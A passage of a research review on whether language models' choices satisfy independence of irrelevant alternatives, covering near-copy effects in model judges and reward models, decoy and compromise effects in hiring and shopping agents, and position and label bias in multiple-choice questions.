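If a model scores each option separately, it satisfies Luce's axiom, so adding an option cannot change the odds between the others, apart from small measurement errors. If it reads the whole list first, as with the lettered questions described earlier, a new option can change the gap between the scores of A and B. Jev seems to do this, because adding options with almost no probability changed its odds, whereas dividing fixed scores by a larger sum would have left them the same. The odds still changed when the experimenters replaced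 the option names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the meaning into a description. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev's score for each option depends on the other options, but they could not look inside the model to check.

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, an open model of the same type whose design is public. Laya reads the text, the question and all the options together, and its final layers let the representations of the options influence one another before it scores them. They chose one wrong option as a fixed rival and added the others step by step. The gap between the logits of the correct option and the rival grew by 0.24 to 0.54 each time the list doubled in length, and by 0.80 to 2.07 in a version they had trained further. Part of that difference comes from the larger scale of the second version's logits. Its gaps started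 at 17 to 26, against 4 to 5 for the original, and it divides all its logits by 5 before computing probabilities.

Laya's odds moved towards the correct answer as the list grew, whereas unrelated padding moved Jev's towards the wrong one. Joint reading evidently allows the odds to shift in either direction. Laya's software also changes the odds, independently of reading, by dividing the logits by a temperature that depends on the number of options (1.91 for two, 1.00 for six to ten). A constant logit gap of 3.6 would produce log-odds of 1.9 in a list of two and 3.6 in a list of eight. Khan and colleagues removed this effect by using the undivided logits, but somebody comparing Laya's published probabilities would see it as a change in preference.

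They also tested how well choices between pairs of options predict choices from a long list. For each question, they paired the correct option with each wrong one, and predicted that Laya would answer correctly from the full list only if it chose the correct option in every pair. The predicted accuracy was within 5 percentage points of Laya's real accuracy for lists of 12 and 24 options. But when they combined the pairwise odds into a probability for the correct option, as IIA allows, the result differed from the probability Laya gave that option in the full list by 9 to 23 percentage points on average.

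Kev-4B's stability had drawbacks. A scorer that satisfies Luce's axiom cannot adjust for two options that mean the same thing, so the paraphrase took probability from the correct label almost as the axiom predicts. Kev-4B was the most accurate of the three with two options but lost the most accuracy when the list grew, since each added option is another chance for a wrong label to get the highest score. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option has a similar drawback.

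Qwen's shifts of 0.7 to 1.1 are harder to generalise from because it is a small model without instruction training and did barely better than chance on the two-option questions. For the paraphrase, its typical pair shift was large but its average was close to zero, because the odds moved a long way in both directions. Larger chatbots may be steadier, but their odds are unlikely to stay fixed. When Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio worse than the two already offered, the odds between those two changed in all seven models whose logits they could read.

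### Near-copies before language-model judges

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the near-copy effect in choices between chatbot answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where people see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each a single score s and assumes that

ln( P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ) = s(i) − s(j)

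This is Luce's axiom for choices between pairs, with a strength of exp(s) for each model. Elimination by aspects predicts that the axiom will fail for near-copies. If two recordings of a symphony differ only in sound quality, people should always choose the better-sounding one, even though they choose each recording about equally often over a different piece of music.

People's votes show a milder version of this. In 1.8 million Arena votes, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. But these votes cannot show how adding a third answer would change the odds, because Arena never displays more than two.

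To test that, Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four others (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each picked the best answer from a menu of three. One menu held answers from two related models, S₁ and S₂, and from an outsider, T. The comparison menu replaced S₂ with an unrelated model, U. The measure was

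δ = ln( P(T) / P(S₁) ) with S₂ on the menu − ln( P(T) / P(S₁) ) with U on the menu

Under Luce's axiom, δ is zero. If S₂ is chosen mostly at the expense of the related answer S₁, δ is positive. Suppose all the answers are equally strong and S₂ is an exact duplicate of S₁. Elimination by aspects would then give T a probability of 1/2 and S₁ a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/3 each on the comparison menu. The odds of T over S₁ would be 2 instead of 1, so δ would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

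Each answer appeared in every position equally often, but that was not enough to rule out a false result. If a judge sometimes picks a position regardless of content, every answer's share moves towards one third. How much this changes the odds between T and S₁ depends on how many votes the third answer takes, so Bakshi and colleagues chose U to be about as strong as S₂.

With choices pooled over all the prompts, δ averaged +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), and it was positive for all four judges. The result was the same with a randomly chosen U. A shift of 0.10 raises the odds of T over S₁ by about a tenth and is roughly one seventh of the shift that exact copies would produce in the idealised case.

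The average effect fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.09, when the experimenters compared the odds within each prompt and then combined the comparisons. The effect was clear for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at +0.12 each, but the estimates for Gemini and Claude were slightly negative and compatible with zero. So two judges responded to the third answer as the near-copy argument predicts, but for the other two the pooled result may have another cause.

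That cause can be the pooling itself. Suppose a judge obeys Luce's axiom exactly on every prompt. On a coding prompt, the related models S₁ and S₂ each have a strength of 3 and T has 1. On a poetry prompt, S₁ and S₂ each have 1 and T has 3. The unrelated model U has a strength of 2 on both prompts.

| Third answer | Prompt | P(S₁) | P(third answer) | P(T) | Odds of T over S₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
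| U | Coding | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| U | Poetry | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| U | Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| S₂ | Coding | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| S₂ | Poetry | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| S₂ | Average | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.18 |

Adding S₂ doesn't change the odds between T and S₁ on any single prompt, but it raises the odds computed from the averages across prompts from 1.00 to 1.18 (δ = +0.17). This happens because S₂ is strongest on the coding prompt, where S₁ gets most of its votes, so it takes more votes from S₁ than from T. An experimenter who saw only the averages would report a violation of IIA, even though the judge satisfies IIA on every prompt.

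The judges' choices are consistent with this explanation. Across prompts, a model's success correlated at 0.35 with that of another version of the same model, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. Pooling cannot explain the results for Jev or Laya in the same way, because both studies computed each shift within a single question before averaging.

### When IIA is the wrong standard

Averaging over people can break IIA in the same way as averaging over prompts. Xu and colleagues give the example of a program that guesses a person's favourite pet by offering the words "dog" and "cat". Half of people prefer dogs, so each word gets half of the choices. If the program also offers "feline", the dog lovers still choose "dog", and the cat lovers split between "cat" and "feline". The shares should then be 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 for each of the other words. A system that kept the odds between "dog"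 and "cat" fixed would have to give "dog" 1/3, even though half of people still prefer dogs.

When options overlap, a shift in the odds between two of them is not evidence of an unstable preference. A better standard is for the odds between distinct ideas to stay fixed, however many ways of expressing each idea are on the list. Jev comes close to meeting this standard when paraphrases are added, since its family log-odds stay nearly constant. It fails when an unrelated news topic is added, because the odds shift even though the topic shares nothing with either banking request.

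The same mistake can affect how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose their preferred answer to a prompt, a reward model learns from those choices to give each answer a score r, and the developer tunes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The reward model usually assumes that people's choices follow Luce's axiom, with exp(r) as each answer's strength. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and they choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. If the people who like the popular kind split evenly between its two answers, the choice probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To reproduce them, the reward model has to score the less popular kind higher, by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. With only one answer of each kind, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the popular kind correctly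 scores higher, by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

Xu and colleagues produced this failure in a real reward model, using answers to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the human annotators, with instructions that made it favour the informative answers about 70% of the time. After training on pairs with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. After training on sets with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it did worse than chance. The annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but three answers now split that share, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the single concise answer. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in practice, but it used only one prompt and a deliberately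 lopsided mixture, so it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs.

Training on pairs, the usual format, avoids this problem. But some methods fail even with pairs, because they use the language model's own probability of writing an answer as that answer's reward. If people choose the popular kind of answer 60% of the time, such a method makes each popular answer 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. With 10 ways to write the popular kind and 100 ways to write the other, the popular kind makes up 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of what the model writes. Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one.

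Bakshi and colleagues found that near-copies cause trouble in Chatbot Arena, but they consider it unresolved whether ordinary pairwise reward models have the same trouble. Much of the training data for reward models compares two answers from the same model, which are often very similar. However, a reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt, while Arena gives a model one score for all prompts, so any part of the Arena effect that comes from pooling prompts need not carry over. In 177,467 human choices between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that choices between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as the baseline. When they fitted only the part of the data intended for training reward models, the figure was 1.02, with an interval that included 1.

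## Can an inferior option change which good option a model picks?

Most options added in the experiments above were near-copies of an existing option or had little to do with it. Shops more often add a product that competes with the existing ones on price and quality, and sometimes one that no sensible buyer would choose. Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones. A costs $100 and has a quality rating of 60 out of 100, B costs $200 and has a rating of 80, and half of all buyers choose each. Psychologists have names for four things that can happen to the odds between A and B when the shop adds a third pair.

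| Added pair | Compared with B | Result | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $220, rating 75 | Worse on both counts | B gains on A | Attraction effect |
| $220, rating 75 | Worse on both counts | A gains on B | Repulsion effect |
| $205, rating 81 | Almost the same | A gains on B | Similarity effect |
| $300, rating 100 | Dearer and better, so B is now in the middle | B gains on A | Compromise effect |

The $220 pair is a decoy. B dominates it, meaning B is better in every respect, but A does not, because A has a lower quality rating than the decoy. Researchers call B the target and A the competitor.

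A similarity effect need not violate regularity. If the $205 pair takes 20% of buyers, all of them from B, then B falls from 50% to 30% and A stays at 50%. The odds between A and B have changed, which violates IIA, but neither has gained share. A decoy can violate regularity because hardly anyone buys it. If 2% choose the decoy, 42% choose A and 56% choose B, then B's share has risen by six points. A weaker attraction effect might not violate regularity. If 10% choose the decoy, 41% choose A and 49% choose B, the odds have moved towards B although its share has fallen.

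The two measures can differ much more with compromise, because the $300 pair is a reasonable purchase. If the shares become 25% for A, 40% for B and 35% for the new pair, an experimenter who counted only how often people chose B would record a ten-point decline, even though B's log-odds against A rose from 0 to 0.47.

We also can't tell from the odds which of the two original options changed. *DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a neural network for predicting choices, describes an option's utility as a fixed part plus corrections for the other options available. If a decoy raises the log-odds of B over A, the correction for the decoy may have raised B's utility or lowered A's.

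### Decoys and human buyers

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982, and Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect in 1989. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) give the example of the retailer Williams-Sonoma, which sold more of its existing bread maker after introducing a larger, more expensive one, even though the existing model's price and quality had not changed. They favour an explanation based on salience, in which buyers give extra weight to whatever stands out from the average of the products on show.

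Other theories predict opposite effects from the same decoy, so repulsion is no harder to explain than attraction. The $220 headphones widen the gap between the lowest and highest price from $100 to $120 but leave the range of quality at 20 points. Guo and colleagues describe one theory in which larger differences attract more attention, so price would matter more and A would gain. In another theory, a given difference counts for less when the range around it is wider, so the $100 between A and B would matter less and B would gain.

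A simple rule can also produce an attraction effect without a compromise effect. One such rule ranks the three pairs of headphones by price and by quality, gives 3 points to the best pair on each, 2 to the next and 1 to the worst, and adds up the points. A and B tie without the decoy, but when it is available, A gets 3 + 1 = 4 and B gets 2 + 3 = 5. If the $300 pair replaces the decoy, all three pairs get 4. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a rule of this kind can never make the middle option the most popular one. So an attraction effect in a person or a model is no reason to expect a compromise effect.

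Researchers disagree about how robust the attraction effect is in people. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, cite two 2014 papers that failed to replicate it and a reply by Huber and his co-authors, who argue that it reappears when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. One of the two papers, by Shane Frederick and colleagues, found the effect mainly when products were described with numbers, and seldom when people saw or tasted them. Experiments on language models nearly always describe the options with numbers in text, so they test for the effect in the format where people show it most reliably.

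### The first tests on language models

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested whether training a model to follow instructions makes it more susceptible to decoys. They asked models to choose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating, and then added a decoy that was worse than one of the two, called the target. They used every order of the options. The score is the share of prompts on which the model chose the target with a decoy present, minus the share without one.

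| Model | Trained on instructions | Target is the dearer product | Target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Yes | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | No | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | No | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | +0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction training introduces or strengthens the bias. An instruction-trained model has the highest score in each family, but an attraction effect should favour the target whether it is the more expensive or the cheaper product, and no model in the table has a positive score in both cases. Flan-T5's scores look more like a shift towards cheap products when the list gets longer, and Mistral Instruct's like a shift towards expensive ones.

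The baseline is also a problem, because both of DaVinci's scores are close to the −0.17 that random choice would produce. A model picking at random would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three. Some of the apparent growth in bias may therefore only mean that the trained models responded to the products at all.

Valkanova and Yordanov's experiment is more convincing. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter and choose the best candidate for jobs in six occupations. In one prompt, for a nurse, the target has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care. The competitor has six and three, and the decoy has two and five. The target beats the decoy on both counts, but the competitor beats it on only one. The prompt states that the two qualifications are equally important, so the target and the competitor are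 equally qualified. They averaged the results over all candidate orders because both models had a strong position bias. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and estimated GPT-4's from 600 answers per condition.

Adding the decoy raised the target's probability in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. These results violate regularity because the probability itself rose, not only the odds. GPT-4 did not show the effect when choosing a mechanical engineer until the experimenters gave the decoy the same degree as the target.

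They then tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. Decoys worse than only the target helped the target, those worse than only the competitor helped the competitor, and those worse than both made little difference. A general drift towards one type of candidate could not produce this pattern. The result for decoys worse than both differs from Buchanan and Foster's, where a portfolio worse than both others changed the odds.

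GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. Adding a third candidate with one year of one kind of experience and eight years of the other made the target the middle option, and GPT-4 became more likely to pick it. When the third candidate was the most balanced of the three, GPT-4 became less likely to pick the target.

In one part of the study, the target and the competitor had opposite genders, which the prompt conveyed only through "his" or "her". The decoy helped the target more when it had the same gender as the target, even though gender has no bearing on the job. This difference was significant for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. Neither warning the models about the decoy effect nor rewording the recruiter's role removed the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name.

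Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects and found all four. Context also affected the models' choices when the prompt asked for suggestions or for pros and cons instead of a decision. A decoy can't both attract and repel in the same choice, so finding both effects suggests that details such as the decoy's exact position determine which one occurs.

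Decoys can affect ratings as well as choices. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, asked people and language models to judge the credibility of web pages about COVID-19 treatments. The models tended to rate a misleading page as more credible when a more blatantly false one appeared in the same search results. People showed the effect too, but in fewer topics and conditions. Larger and newer models were better at telling good information from bad, but decoys still affected their ratings.

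### Digital twins

All of this evidence comes from models that are now old, and a replication with new products gave a different result. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, which are language models that receive one person's answers to more than 500 questions and then respond as that person. In one of its 19 studies, 501 people and their twins each made three purchases: one from two products, one with a decoy added, and one with a third product that made the target a compromise. The researchers invented the products, which were printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality, so the model could not have seen them in training.

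| Effect of the third product on choosing the target | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | +0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | +0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

The figures are regression coefficients on the log-odds scale. The people showed an attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed a compromise effect overall, although the people who spent longer on their decisions did.

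The twins' negative compromise figure could arise without a reversal of the effect, because the regression compares choosing the target with choosing anything else. A good third product takes some of the target's share even if the odds between the original two stay the same. Suppose a twin chooses the target 90% of the time from two products, and a third product then takes 10% of each one's share. The target falls to 81%, and its log-odds against everything else fall from 2.20 to 1.45, but IIA still holds. The twins also chose the target far more often than people did in every condition, by about 2.8 in log-odds. If people chose it half the time, the twins would choose it about 94% of the time, leaving very little room for a decoy to increase its share. Peng and colleagues have good evidence that the twins did not behave like the people they imitated, but weaker evidence about whether the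 third product changed the twins' relative preferences.

In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues found a similarity effect but no attraction effect in the decision model Jev, so not all newer systems share the pattern seen in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Shopping and travel agents

People now let language models buy things for them, and several experiments have tested models on artificial shop pages. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pages with eight products in two rows. They generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional labels. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its log-odds of being chosen by 1.22 for Claude, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini. For Claude,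 this more than tripled the odds.

However, this experiment can't detect a decoy effect, because every page in a category had the same eight products. Allouah and colleagues also fitted the choices with a version of Luce's axiom, in which a product's strength depends only on its own features and position, so their analysis assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) instead of testing it.

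A decoy can only work as intended if the model registers that it is worse. In another test from the same study, models chose among several listings that were identical except that one had a customer rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the better listing 72% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 15% for GPT-4.1. Errors were rarer when the difference was larger. An experiment with a subtle decoy might therefore find no effect because the model overlooked the difference.

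Some models respond so strongly to one attribute that a decoy could do little to change their choice. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, in which ratings, prices and persuasive messages affected the models more than they affect people. In the most extreme case, a higher rating made o4 Mini 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product.

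A test from November 2026 comes closer to answering this question because it added and removed a product. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes 6,156 shopping trips by nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On each trip, a model chose a Christmas present from ten listings, whose order varied. One listing was a fake with a perfect rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price about a quarter of the usual one. The experimenter also ran every set of listings without the fake. In those runs, a listing with 4.9 stars got 78% of the purchases and a cheaper one got 16%.

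Unlike an ordinary decoy, the fake listing looks better than everything else, but the design could still test IIA. If the fake gets 37% of purchases and the odds among the real listings stay the same, the 4.9-star listing should get 78% of the remaining 63%, or 49% of all purchases, and the cheaper one should get 10%. Each model has to be tested separately, because Claude Opus never bought the fake and Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time. Pooling the models could change the odds even if each one satisfied IIA, as pooling prompts did for the language-model judges. Search Engine Journal has released every request and answer, so anyone can run this check.

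Travel agents have been tested less in this way. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and services. They could estimate how much each feature was worth to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro from the models' answers, but several smaller models just chose the first room. The models never had a third room to choose from, so the estimates would predict choices from a full page of rooms only if independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) held.

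Agents in a simulated marketplace at Microsoft had far longer lists to choose from, and they tended to struggle when they had too many options (Nawrocki, 2025, *Agentic AI Is Still Prone to Human-Type Mistakes*). That is a reason for caution about long lists, but it doesn't show whether an inferior product changes the choice between two good ones.

### Does a decoy effect show a human bias?

Itzhak and colleagues' scores for the decoy effect range from −0.18 to +0.24 and change sign with the price of the target. These scores don't support a decoy effect in line with the shifts of 20% to 30% found in people, although *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites the work as evidence of one. The paper counts decoys among the weaknesses that sellers could exploit in AI shoppers.

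The recruiter experiment shows a decoy effect in two models, but the two main candidates were equally good. The recruiter therefore had to choose on some other basis, and could favor the one who clearly beat the third candidate without making a worse hire. The effect would matter more if the decoy made a model choose a candidate who was otherwise clearly worse. An experimenter could test this by gradually weakening the candidate the decoy is meant to favor and recording when the decoy stops working.

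Another possible explanation is that the test material is familiar. Many textbooks and web pages describe the decoy effect, usually with two products, a price and a quality rating, so a model may reproduce the published result because it learned it in training. Peng and colleagues found a clear example with a different bias, the tendency to stay with a default. They used a well-known organ-donation question word for word, and a question about green energy in which they had changed the company names. The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, although the actual people showed none. When organ donation was the default, 88% of the twins remained donors, compared with 61% of the people. For green energy, the people showed a large default effect and the twins showed no significant one. Familiarity could also explain why the attraction effect was missing with newly invented products,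 but so could the twins' strong preference for the target.

If models shared the human bias, the effect should grow and shrink under the same conditions as it does in people. The evidence is mixed. Valkanova and Yordanov's models, like people, mostly ignored candidates who were worse than both others, but Xie and colleagues found that the effects depend on the added option's position somewhat differently in models and people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar mismatch with other cues. Describing a purchase as a special treat made models choose the premium product much more often, as it does with people, but paying with a gift card had only a small effect on models, although similar changes have a substantial effect on people. So when an added option or cue shifts models' choices in the same direction as people's, that is only weak evidence that the cause is the same.

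An added product can also give the buyer information. A buyer who sees only the first two pairs of headphones may not know whether $200 is a fair price for a rating of 80. The decoy shows that another maker charges $220 for a rating of 75, which makes B look like good value. A buyer who then switches to B is responding sensibly to new evidence, as Sen's guest did with the apples.

A model can also infer what is normal from the range of products, which would justify some compromise effects. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, Claude Opus 5 had to buy coffee for someone who had stated no preferences. It chose a medium roast in 48 of 50 runs and called this the safest choice for an unknown drinker, which is a reasonable way to buy for a stranger. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 saw the same 20 products and favoured a dark roast with the most reviews, so not every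 model favours the middle option.

Information is a less likely explanation for the recruiter results, because the prompt gave the exact qualifications and said that they were equally important. An experimenter could test this directly by describing the decoy in two prompts but offering it as an option in only one. If the model is responding only to information, making the decoy available should not change its choices. Valkanova and Yordanov ran a similar test with phantom candidates, who were better than the target but could not be hired because they had no work permit. The phantoms also shifted choices towards the target, but less consistently than ordinary decoys did. Availability may therefore matter, although phantoms also differ from ordinary decoys in quality.

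## How often does reordering the options change an answer?

Reordering a question's options usually leaves their content unchanged. If the question has a correct answer and a model picks different options under two orders, at least one pick is wrong, so there is no need to argue about what the model should prefer. The exceptions are options that refer to other options, such as "all of the above", which makes little sense at the top of a list. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 78 questions with such options among 1,140 drawn from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

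### The first measurements

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to find the most and least favourable order of options for each question. The gap in accuracy between the two ranged from 13 to about 75 percentage points. On abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 57% with the original orders, 80% with the most favourable ones and 27% with the least favourable. This 53-point gap is better read as the share of questions that GPT-4 could get either right or wrong, depending on the order, than as the effect of a random shuffle. A shuffle would change accuracy less, because it helps on some questions and hurts on others.

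Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that an answer changes when the model is unsure between its top two or three options and is also biased towards certain places in the list. Of the questions on which order mattered to GPT-4, more than 60% were also ones on which it mattered to InstructGPT, and many had near-synonyms among the options. One asked what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and offered both "overpriced" and "expensive". For over 94% of the sensitive questions, the models also answered that more than one option could be highly probable, but that figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent for questions on which order didn't matter. The overlap between models is better supported. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), which used questions about videos, reports that every pair of models tested changed answers on the same questions more often than chance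 predicts, although many changes occurred in only one of the two.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 53% on MMLU with the answers in their original places, 68% with all of them at A and 41% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5 did best with the answers at C (74%) and worst with them at D (61%). With every answer at A, Llama-30B beat GPT-3.5, which had scored 14 points higher than Llama-30B in the original order.

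### Is it the place or the letter?

Llama-30B and GPT-3.5 both did worst when the correct answers were at D, but this doesn't show whether the letter or the position was responsible. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), for example, the decision model Laya chose A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and B was "rich people", and with a probability of 0.84 after the swap, when A was "rich people". Laya may favor the letter A (label bias) or the first option (position bias), and an ordinary list can't separate the two because A always comes first.

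In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific papers chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times in 50 questions. D was always the last option, so a preference for the letter can't be distinguished from a preference for the last position. Moving the correct answer through all four positions doesn't separate these biases if the letters stay in place. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test, in which some models avoided D, and acknowledges this limitation.

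To separate the effect of an option's place from the effect of its letter, an experimenter has to print the letters out of order. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong option, and the log-odds of choosing the right one are the sum of three parts. The content contributes d. The place contributes p if the right option comes first and −p if it comes second. The letter contributes l if the right option is labelled A and −l if it is labelled B. The last column uses d = 0.5, p = 0.2 and l = 0.4.

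| The list as printed | Log-odds of the right option | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. right, B. wrong | d + p + l | 1.1 |
| A. wrong, B. right | d − p − l | −0.1 |
| B. right, A. wrong | d + p − l | 0.3 |
| B. wrong, A. right | d − p + l | 0.7 |

An ordinary swap, which compares the first two rows, changes the answer here. Half the difference between those rows is p + l, or 0.6, but the two rows alone can't be used to separate p from l. Between the first and third rows, the options exchange letters but keep their places, so half the difference is l, or 0.4. Between the first and fourth rows, the options exchange places but keep their letters, so half the difference is p, or 0.2. The calculation assumes that the three parts add up and that putting the letters out of order has no effect of its own.

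Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-3.5. In one, they scrambled the letters, so that B might label any of the four positions. In the other, they removed the letters and asked the model to write out its chosen option. To measure bias, they calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was at A, at B, and so on, then took the standard deviation of these figures. They used ARC, a set of school science questions, as well as MMLU.

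| Letters | Spread on MMLU (points) | Spread on ARC (points) | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% |
| Scrambled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% |
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% |

If GPT-3.5 had favoured a position, scrambling the letters would have distributed the benefit across all four and evened out their accuracies. The spread in accuracy hardly changed, which points to label bias. Removing the letters left position bias as the only possible kind, and little bias remained. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a main cause, though removing the letters also changed how the model had to answer. Position bias was irregular across their 20 models. Without letters, it remained pronounced in Llama-30B, and the spread on MMLU and ARC grew slightly in Llama-2-70B.

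Newer evidence gives more weight to position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the options from a Ukrainian examination for judges without the questions. An aversion to the first option barely changed when Ovcharov replaced the letters with Cyrillic ones or with digits. However, a dislike of first labels would produce the same result, because "1" comes first in its series just as "A" does. Zheng and colleagues had also found that digits barely reduced the bias, and took this as support for label bias. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that models writing exam questions put the correct answer first more often when the letters are removed, so these models have a position bias too. Both biases evidently exist, and their relative strength has to be measured for each model.

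Preferences for particular letters and places don't explain every changed answer, even together. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes a test on questions with 20 options, only a few of which were serious candidates. When the experimenters moved only the candidates among their places, 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed. When they kept the candidates' letters and places the same and rearranged only the options that the model had practically ruled out, 15.3% changed. A full shuffle changed 17.8%. Gemma 4 12B showed the same pattern with smaller figures (7.2%, 6.0% and 11.0%). A preference for particular letters or places cannot explain the changes caused by rearranging only the ruled-out options. That result resembles the earlier finding that adding an option with almost no probability can change the odds between the leading ones.

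### One score, two behaviours

Researchers often summarise a model's order effects with a single number that measures how unevenly its answers are spread across the option letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that this number is the product of two quantities with different meanings.

To test whether order changes the answer to a question with K options, the experimenter asks it K times and rotates the list by one place each time, so that every option appears once in every place. A question flips if the model doesn't choose the same content each time, and the flip rate F is the share of questions that flip. In one of Ok and colleagues' examples, the small model Phi-3-mini had to say whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It answered A in all four rotations, so it chose heat once and each wrong option once. Heat was option A in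 the original order, so a test that used only that order would have marked the model correct.

A question that doesn't flip contributes equally to every letter. Its chosen option visits each place once, so each letter receives exactly 1/K of its answers, whether the option is right or wrong. Only the flipping questions can make the totals uneven. If g(r) is the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r, then letter r's share of all the answers is

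f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × ( g(r) − 1/K )

Every letter's deviation from an even share is therefore F times its deviation among the flipping questions. Multiplying all the deviations by F multiplies their standard deviation by F, so

SD(f) = F × SD(g)

Ok and colleagues call SD(g) the positional skew. Each letter keeps the same position in this design, so the skew combines position bias and label bias.

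For example, a model answering four-option questions might have a flip rate of 0.2, with its flipping answers spread 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 over A to D. The deviations from 0.25 are 0.30 and three times −0.10. Their squares average 0.03, which has a square root of 0.173, so the score is 0.2 × 0.173 = 0.035. Calculating the standard deviation from the shares of all the answers gives the same result. A's share is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.31 and every other letter's is 0.23, and the standard deviation of those four shares is 0.035.

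Two other invented models have exactly the same totals.

| | Flip rate | Flipping answers on A, B, C, D | Skew | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.08 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.433 | 0.035 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.173 | 0.035 |
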